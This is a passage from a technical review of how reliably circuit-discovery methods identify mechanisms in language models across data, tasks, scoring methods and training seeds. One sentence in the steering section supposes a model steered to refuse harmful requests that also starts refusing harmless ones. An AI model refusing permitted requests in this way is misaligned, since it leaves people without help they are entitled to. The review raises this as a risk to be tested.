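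The second warning came from Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified an attention head in the second layer. A head computes where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. The researchers kept only the few directions along which these vectors varied most. On new sentences with familiar bracket structures, four directions were enough for the simplified model to give almost the same answers as the original. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

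Another simplification made each head attend to a single token. The simplified model matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original. In larger models trained on Java code, simplified heads were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the model had to repeat an earlier name. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head (one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it), left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in the other languages.

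One likely cause is that directions with little variation in the familiar data can matter a great deal on other data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the network's two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept. Circuit discovery carries a similar risk because it discards edges with little average effect on the sampled prompts.

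### Rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested circuits directly by changing only how common the words in the prompt were. In their copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. The meaning of the words doesn't help, so the same method should work for any of them.

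The researchers used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, because their training text is public. They counted how often each word occurs in that text and formed four frequency bands, centred on about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same distribution of word lengths. A control condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. For each model and condition, the researchers generated three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 datasets). They chose ACDC's pruning threshold on the control condition and used it for all the others, so that differences between the bands' circuits could not come from different thresholds.

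At first sight the circuits seem to specialise. In the four larger models, those for rare words contain more edges than those for common words. Two circuits from the same band also overlap slightly more than two from different bands:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
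| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The differences between circuits for different word-frequency bands are statistically reliable but tiny. Most of the variation appears even between two searches on words from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches, yet a circuit found on one dataset performed just as well on the others. A researcher who ran one search per band would see an overlap of 0.37 and could easily conclude that the model processes rare words differently from common ones.

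The accuracy columns give little support for that conclusion. On average, a circuit's accuracy drops by only one to three percentage points when tested on words from another condition. The smallest model is a poor test because, even intact, it gets only 30% of the rarest words right.

One loss in Pythia-1.4B was larger than the averages suggest. Circuits from the two bands of more common words scored 71.7% on the two bands of rarer words, where the bands' own circuits scored 80% and 86%. Circuits from the rarer words lost nothing on the more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. This is plausible, but by the standard of Rai and colleagues it would count as transfer in one direction only, so "interchangeable" is slightly too strong for the largest model.

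### A shared core

The edges that the circuits shared across all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. These edges included the known copying mechanism, in which one head records which word came before each word and an induction head uses that record to find what to copy.

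The researchers also tested whether the remaining edges were specific to their own band. They started with the edges common to all conditions, added those described as specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.76 on the edges' own band and by 0.73 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

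This result may be weaker than it looks. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit. This would happen if the researchers had added everything else in the band's circuit, including edges shared with several other bands, which would naturally help on those bands too. It would also explain why, in another analysis in the same paper, edges unique to one band add almost nothing once the edges shared by three conditions are in place. The transfer of whole circuits doesn't depend on this experiment and remains the better evidence.

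The researchers also ran a test without circuits, copying the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better than swaps between bands. But the swaps worked best in late layers, including the last layer of two models. The stream may already hold the answer by then, so a successful swap shows that the model represents answers from all bands alike, but shows much less about how it found them.

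Frequency did affect the timing of the processing. Researchers can convert the residual stream after each layer into a provisional prediction. For rare words, this prediction settled on the final answer at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The cause is unknown. The difference is compatible with a single mechanism, but it means that the model does not process the bands in exactly the same way.

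The evidence suggests that there is one copying mechanism and that the circuit search keeps different parts of it. As in the tiny XOR networks, a difference in structure does not prove a difference in mechanism, so researchers have to measure how well each circuit transfers to new inputs.

### Which connections the test restores

A transfer test is informative only if it runs the circuit the search found. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways of running it. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to head C. In edge-level evaluation, B receives A's normal signal and C receives a corrupted one. In source-level evaluation, A counts as part of the circuit, so both B and C receive its normal signal. The second method therefore tests a larger circuit than the researcher reports.

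In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions scored 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points. An incomplete set of edges can look almost perfect at source level because the test supplies the missing connections.

The 85-point figure applies to this deliberately incomplete set, not to ordinary circuits. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already scored 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. Source-level evaluation is a bigger problem when comparing circuits, because two circuits with the same components but different edges become identical. Each would then pass a transfer test on the other's data, whether or not its own edges could perform the task. Miller and colleagues had found a related effect in the IOI circuit, whose score changed when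 they ablated unlisted edges instead of whole heads.

### A task with two mechanisms

A test that never finds a difference may be insensitive. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task that needs two mechanisms. Each prompt begins with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. After the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a table it memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different correct answers.

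Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different parts of the model. In one model, ablating the attention heads after the first layer reduced copying from 100% to 0% and left recall from the table intact. Ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers reduced recall to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models passed this check.

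In these six, the search and the transfer test both detected the difference. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and on the other rule's prompts they chose the correct answer from two options only 58% of the time, not far above guessing. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

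This shows that the method does not classify every pair of circuits as equivalent. But the case is easy because one mechanism depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a language model might differ much less, for instance by using the same heads to read different signals, as Franco and colleagues found for IOI in GPT-2 small.

### The same test on verb agreement

The researchers repeated the main comparison on a task closer to ordinary language. The prompts had the form "The [subject] near the [other noun]", with one noun singular and the other plural, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". The nouns varied in frequency. This produced another 75 circuits, and the main comparison used three frequency bands with matched word lengths.

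Circuits from different bands again transferred well. They did between 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points better on their own band, and only the largest of these differences, in Pythia-410M, was statistically significant. Edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. But rare nouns did not consistently have larger circuits, and in four of the five models transfer was better in the opposite direction. Those two patterns therefore seem specific to the copying task and not true of rare words in general.

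By contrast, the agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found for two groups of templates had almost nothing in common. The prompts here all share one template, so changing the nouns may disturb a circuit less than changing the sentence form. But the two studies used different models and search methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How small a difference the test could miss

For copying, the smallest own-band advantage the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test detected advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these advantages to the ablation method because they disappear when zeros replace the excluded signals. In the three largest models, however, zeros reduce every circuit's accuracy to almost nothing, so an advantage could hardly appear. A small real specialisation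 therefore remains possible.

The test could not detect two other kinds of difference. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and appear to share it. The circuits also consist of whole heads and MLP blocks, so the test would miss any difference in the features that rare and common words activate inside the same block. The study therefore provides little evidence about superposition either way.

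The results also rest mainly on ACDC. The researchers checked them with EAP-IG, which chose quite different edges and also showed no consistent own-band advantage. But EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy, so its circuits are a rougher test.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Another response to changing data is to build the circuit only from parts that do not depend on particular examples, as *Certified Circuits* does. Its procedure has four steps:

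1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a fixed probability.
2. Run the search on what remains and record which parts it keeps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Include a part if nearly all runs keep it and exclude it if nearly all runs drop it. If the vote is less clear, abstain, which also leaves the part out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from the deletions. In the image experiments, the deletion rate was 60% and the required majority 95%. If someone replaces one image, the new one survives deletion in only 40% of runs, so at most 40% of the votes can change. A part that had 95% of the votes still has at least 55%. With two replaced images, at least one would survive in 64% of runs, which is too many for any guarantee. In general, with deletion rate p and required majority τ, the guarantee covers r edits as long as

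τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

An edit can add, remove or replace one example. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, since 1,000 runs only estimate the true vote.

The paper's claim that the certified circuit would not change is a little too strong, because the proof shows only that the majority vote would not change. If one image were replaced, a part's vote could fall from 95% to 55%, and a new run of the procedure would then abstain on that part and drop it. The certificate also does not cover faithfulness.

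Some of the certificates cover a surprisingly large number of edits, as many as 59 in a dataset of 100 prompts for GPT-2 small. Covering 59 edits requires deleting each prompt with 99% probability before each search, which leaves one prompt on average and none about 37% of the time. The guarantee is so wide because any given edited prompt is almost always deleted before the search.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar images and prompts

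Whether certified circuits work on other data is a matter for experiment. *Certified Circuits* tested image classifiers on 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with one circuit for each class. It then tested the same circuits on photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A), on objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV) and on blurred images (ImageNet-C). The language tests used GPT-2 small on IOI, a harder version of IOI and Greater-Than, with distracting clauses added to the new prompts. These are the best accuracies over all circuit sizes, with the image results for a classifier called ResNet-101:

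| Test data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| IOI, new prompts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Harder IOI, new prompts | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Greater-Than, new prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The image results don't show that the circuits explain the model. The full model recognises 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so a circuit that reproduced its behaviour would also score about 7%. The certified circuits score 94% because the test runs each class's circuit only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Removing parts that support other classes therefore raises the score, whether or not it makes the circuit more faithful to the model.

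In the circuit for digital watches, the certified parts responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the parts the procedure left out responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches but are not part of the watch. Requiring a 95% majority gave better results than a simple majority over the same 1,000 runs, so averaging alone does not explain the gains. The gains were much smaller in an image transformer, where certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

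For language tasks, the clearest benefit of certification is smaller circuits. On familiar prompts, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer edges. The evidence that they transfer better is weak. On the harder IOI prompts, certified circuits scored 0.91 and ordinary ones 0.85, a difference of six prompts in 100, and the certified score is the best from nine combinations of deletion rate and required majority.

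*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every change to an input within a small range. Circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs were about the same size but often failed for some change within that range. According to *Certified Circuits*, the need for exact verification has so far limited this approach to small models and simple image datasets. Making tiny changes to an image's pixels is also a much narrower test than using a new set of photographs or words.

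If a model has several routes to the same answer, keeping only the parts that almost every run selects can remove all of them. Suppose any one of three edges can carry a signal and each run keeps one at random. Each edge is then selected in about a third of the runs, so the procedure abstains on all three and the circuit loses the signal. The Pythia results suggest this may happen in practice, since the edges common to all five conditions did much worse than those found in at least three.

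## Comparison across tasks: whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can pass every test of changed wording and data and still reveal little about its task. A model needs some of its parts for everything it does. These parts make a circuit look both stable and important, because a search will find them for any task and any sample of prompts, and the model fails without them. A faithfulness score can't detect this, since a faithful circuit may contain much that its task doesn't need, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits did. Researchers have to compare a circuit with circuits for other tasks to find out whether it belongs to its own.

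In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani made this comparison for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions (ARC). They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They built one kind of circuit from components (234 to 1,188 per model) and another from single neurons (about 230,000 to 350,000 per model).

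### Reuse, necessity and specificity

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored every part of the model and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these 1,000 circuits. They then calculated three quantities:

reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit

necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

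specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

Unlike a faithfulness test, these tests set the circuit's outputs to zero and leave the rest of the model running. The control set contains the same number and type of parts as the circuit, drawn at random from outside it.

Suppose each prompt's circuit for addition has ten components, and on average nine of them belong to the task circuit. Reuse is then 90%. The intact model gets 80% of the sums right. Removing the control set lowers this to 60%, and removing the addition circuit lowers it to 20%, so necessity is (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.5. If removing the circuits for other tasks lowers accuracy to 21% on average, that is a drop of 59 points, compared with 60 for the addition circuit. The specificity gap is one point, so the circuit is consistent and necessary but not specific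 to addition.

The component circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG fit this description closely:

| Circuit | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Neuron circuits show the opposite pattern. Removing one harms its own task far more than removing another task's circuit does, but only a small fraction of the neurons that matter for one prompt also matter for most other prompts. The contrast remained when Li and Subramani removed circuits by substituting average activations instead of zeros. Under EAP-IG, the specificity gap was then 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

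### Circuits made of almost every MLP block

The component results depend heavily on MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a prompt's circuit is limited to 24 components. For addition, nearly all 24 were MLP blocks, and the other tasks averaged between 20 and 22 MLP blocks.

This makes high reuse almost inevitable. If the search picked 24 of the 26 blocks at random for each prompt, each block would appear in about 92% of the prompts' circuits. All 26 would then enter the task circuit, reuse would be 100%, and every task would have the same circuit. High reuse in the Gemma models therefore shows that EAP-IG gives MLP blocks high scores, but not that it finds the same mechanism on every prompt. The low specificity is also expected, because a model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task.

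The Llama and Qwen models have many more heads, so their circuits for different tasks overlap less, by about 0.4 compared with about 0.8 in the Gemma models. Their specificity gaps under EAP-IG are still between −0.6 and 2.7 points, perhaps because their circuits also include most of the MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belonged to all six task circuits. One of these heads directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Another attended to the problem's key words or symbols, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI.

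Li and Subramani also removed only the components that one task's circuit contained and another's lacked. For most tasks, this damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on the intended one, or more. Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to addition lowered its accuracy by 95%, compared with an average of 25% for the other tasks. Task-specific components can therefore exist, although this search rarely found them.

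A list of components also leaves out the connections between them. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found edge circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, but the median overlap in edges between two tasks was only 0.11, or 0.10 when they excluded the parts common to all the circuits. The circuits also did poorly on each other's tasks, with median faithfulness between 0.01 and 0.14 depending on the kinds of task compared. Two tasks can evidently use the same blocks through different connections, so edge circuits may be specific to their tasks even if component circuits are not.

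### Two scoring methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the list of components more than changing the task did. The reverse was true for neurons, which had an overlap of 0.16 between methods and almost none between most pairs of tasks.

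RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient. To calculate it, RelP treats attention patterns and some other varying factors as constants. For example, many models use the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input u by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on u. At u = −1.28 the output is at its minimum, −0.28, so the gradient is zero. Raising u to 0 would raise the output by 0.28, but the gradient predicts no change. RelP holds the factor at 0.22 and predicts a change of 0.22 × 1.28 = 0.28.

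The improvement can be large for MLP blocks. On IOI in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP's scores and 0.006 for plain gradient scores. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used plain gradients in this comparison, not the averaged gradients of EAP-IG, so it doesn't show which of Li and Subramani's two sets of circuits is better.

Necessity is higher for EAP-IG's component circuits, at 0.56 against 0.11, but this comparison is also inconclusive. In the Gemma models, these circuits contain all but a few MLP blocks, so no control set drawn from outside the circuit can contain as many. Part of the difference in necessity may arise because removing MLP blocks does more damage than removing heads.

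### Heads with the same job in two tasks

Finding that tasks share components can also be useful. A common criticism of circuit research in 2023 was that each circuit explained only one artificial task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) responded to this criticism by studying a second task in GPT-2 Medium. The prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of one of them.

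The colour task seems unrelated to IOI, but in both tasks the model can detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. The repeated name in IOI is the one to avoid, while the repeated word "pencil" in the colour task points to the colour the model should copy. The two circuits had 32 distinct heads in total, and 25 of these were in both, an overlap of 0.78. The IOI circuit also had three S-Inhibition heads and a Negative Mover. In their place, the colour circuit had three heads that passed on information about what was being asked.

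GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The S-Inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all three colours and so didn't help the model pick the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the Negative Mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong.

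This repair was impractical because the researchers had to know the wrong answers in advance. Some improvement was also almost guaranteed, because the Negative Mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The S-Inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the heads that copy the answer then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI algorithm predicts. The S-Inhibition heads apparently do the same job in both tasks, even though the model doesn't normally make good use of them in the colour task.

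Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. The objection applies less to Merullo and colleagues' comparison than to Li and Subramani's own circuits. Merullo and colleagues compared only heads, so MLP blocks can't have produced the overlap. They also note that the published Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially no heads in common with the IOI circuit, which shows that not all heads recur in every task.

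A head shared by two tasks may still have a different role in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that the task can change which facts a head responds to and how its output affects later components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that when two tasks both require a yes-or-no answer, the heads they share only help to produce the answer, while other parts of the model work out what it should be. The same may be true of the multiple-choice tasks in Li and Subramani's study, whose RelP circuits overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86.

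Different heads can also have a similar effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) used a different semantic relation in each search for the heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. The searches found different sets of heads, but these sets shared a component that also worked for other families of relations.

### How much superposition explains

Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one reason component circuits overlap. But an MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can share a block and still use separate neurons in it. The small overlap between neuron circuits suggests that they often do.

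Side effects are a better test, since superposition predicts small losses in unrelated tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with values from a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain but only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The neurons also overlapped more within domains (12.9%) than between them (3.0%).

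This pattern looks more like related tasks reusing neurons than unrelated features sharing them. The 2.5% loss might come from superposition, but disturbing any neurons could cause a similar loss. The side effects were much larger in Li and Subramani's neuron experiments. In Gemma 2 2B, addition and the multiple-choice tasks lost between 26% and 31% of their accuracy when another task's circuit was removed. But these circuits contained about 2,200 neurons on average, and setting so many to zero may do general damage.

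Another limitation of accuracy loss is that many kinds of damage can cause it, so it doesn't show that the removed parts were specific to the task. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared edits to chosen features with edits to random ones. Both removed the model's original answer at similar rates, but random edits almost never produced the intended new answer. Merullo and colleagues' intervention is more informative about specificity because it produced correct answers.

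Superposition is also only one possible reason why few neurons are reused from prompt to prompt. A tenth of the model's neurons is more than 20,000 per prompt, and most of them may hardly matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports almost perfect faithfulness for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with only about 200 neurons. If the other tasks need similarly few, much of each prompt's list is neurons with tiny effects, and their ranking could easily change between prompts. Li and Subramani also found low reuse when they kept only the top 1%, but that is still more than 2,000 neurons.

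If superposition were the main cause, circuits built from SAE features should be more consistent. Li and Subramani tested this only in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while component circuits scored at least 91% on every task. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and roughly ten times smaller. The test is weak evidence against superposition, because the SAEs missed 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer, and another training run might have produced somewhat different features.

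Some of the inconsistency may have a simpler explanation. On IOI, a model may well need different features for "Mary" and "Tiffany", even if it follows the same steps for both. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features for each prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

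### Editing one behaviour without disturbing others

Disabling a component circuit to remove one behaviour is likely to damage others. Disabling a neuron circuit has fewer side effects but may fail to remove the behaviour, as happened in IOI when the neurons shared across prompts were removed. Li and Subramani conclude that controlling a model through its circuits is imprecise. However, their experiments are much cruder than most practical edits because they disable whole components, while an editor might change only some of the weights.

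Ablation may also lead someone editing a model to the wrong weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, note that a component can seem important because it collects or amplifies earlier signals, even if its own weights don't contain the ability. They copy one component's weights from a specially trained model into the original model and measure how much of the trained model's internal state this restores, which tests more directly where training stored the ability.

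Li and Subramani's results apply less directly to steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations and leaves its components in place. *CircuitSteer* (2026) limits the change to the SAE features in a target circuit and reports that this preserves the model's core capabilities. But *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) argues that preserving general ability is only the first of three requirements. Steering should also leave closely related behaviour unchanged, and keep doing so when the inputs change. Most earlier studies tested only fluency or benchmark scores. A model steered to refuse harmful requests could pass those tests and still start refusing harmless requests.

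## Changed models: other training seeds, sizes, stages and families

A circuit that performs a task in one model may not exist in others. Head numbers don't correspond between models, so researchers have to define what counts as the same circuit before they can check whether another model has it.

### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five answers. Parts of two models can correspond in:

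- function, if they do the same job, wherever they are
- position, if they are in the same layer or at the same relative depth
- development, if they appear at the same point in training
- relations, if they connect to other parts in the same way
- configuration, if they occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement and the other four as further evidence. Neuroscientists do something similar when they classify cells by gene activity or connections, even though the wiring differs from brain to brain. Induction heads correspond across models in four of the five ways. Models of many sizes have them, they form at about the same point in training and at similar relative depths, and by definition they work with previous-token heads.

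Trott studied previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine training seeds of each and running them on English stories at 16 points in their training. Trott scored each head by the average share of attention it directed from each token to the one just before.

The timing was very consistent across models. The highest score in each model rose steeply after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), and a single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. The layer where the heads formed varied more. In the smallest model, it tended to be layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and the four sizes had little in common beyond some preference for middle layers. Larger models acquired the behaviour slightly earlier and more strongly, but they also have more heads, which by itself tends to raise the highest score.

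Similar timing is a weak kind of similarity. Any two curves that start low, climb once and level off will correlate strongly, whatever produced them, and here the average correlation was 0.95 even between models of different sizes. Attending to the previous token is also about the simplest useful thing a head can do, which is why Trott chose it. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them.

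### Training the same model fifty times

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether heads of any type reappear when researchers train the same architecture again from another seed. They covered 26 configurations. Of these, 24 were small transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers, which they trained 50 times each, and two were versions of GPT-2 small, which they trained five times each. They scored each head's stability in four steps:

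1. Run two models on the same prompt, and compare the head's attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of the second model. The measure is cosine similarity.
2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep only the score of the best match.
4. Average this score over all the other training runs.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again near the output. Other deep configurations had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through, a range that includes the S-Inhibition heads of GPT-2 small. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

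A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because attention patterns resemble each other for reasons unrelated to function. The first token, for example, can attend only to itself. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of n tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

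Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall probably comes from the measure itself, which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although neither of the two heads being compared has changed what it does.

The matching is also lenient because several heads can share the same best match, which favours layers whose heads are alike. Bali and colleagues found that heads are more alike in early and late layers, and differ most from their neighbours in middle layers. The dip may therefore exaggerate how much less repeatable the middle layers are.

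Stability depends on how researchers train the model. AdamW, a version of the common optimiser Adam, applies weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Using AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, and it typically left the quality of the models' predictions almost unchanged. Bali and colleagues had tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that each correlation compares only the layers of one model, and with two layers it can only be 1 or −1.

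An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not what it copies or how later components use the result. A comparison of patterns could therefore match a Name Mover with a Negative Name Mover, although they have opposite effects on the answer. The comparison also leaves out the MLP blocks. The experiment didn't test any particular circuit, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of circuits would reappear.

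Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream between runs and found it more stable than the heads. They used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. But the result is plausible, because two models could distribute a computation differently across their heads and the heads' outputs could still sum to a similar total.

Superposition might explain some of the differences between seeds. In the toy network of Olah and colleagues, the useful weights matched across two training runs, but the interference weights did not. Attention patterns can't show whether this also happens in language models. Comparing sparse autoencoder features might, but those features also vary with the autoencoder's own seed.

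### One task, several accounts of the algorithm

Networks that do a single mathematical task can be compared more fully, because researchers can try to explain the whole mechanism. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single rearrangement from the set, which the network has to output.

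They proposed that the network represents each operation a as a matrix ρ(a), multiplies the matrices for its two inputs a and b, and gives every possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ exactly undoes the combination of a and b, and the trace is as large as it can be.

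Chughtai and colleagues examined two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. They concluded that every network followed the algorithm. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, however, and the choice and number of sets used varied from seed to seed. Among 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, most used two sets and some used more. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The evidence was against strong universality, under which the same features and circuits would appear every time.

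Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed the shared algorithm itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They used the same setup but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They found neurons that check simple facts about the answer, such as whether it puts a given object in a given place. There are 25 such facts for five objects, and together they identify the rearrangement. A neuron's two inputs cancel to exactly zero when its fact is true. Since only the difference from zero matters, the network should work at least as well with the absolute value in place of the ReLU. Across 128 networks, this change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account doesn't predict.

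In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and that partly reconciles them. They also tested their explanation unusually strictly, by writing a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. For rearrangements of five objects, the program was three times faster than trying them all, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, either the explanation fits less well or the proof is too loose, and a weak guarantee doesn't show which.

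A claim that all networks share an algorithm depends on describing that algorithm correctly. Chughtai and colleagues checked their description in many networks, but repeating an analysis across seeds repeats any mistake in it.

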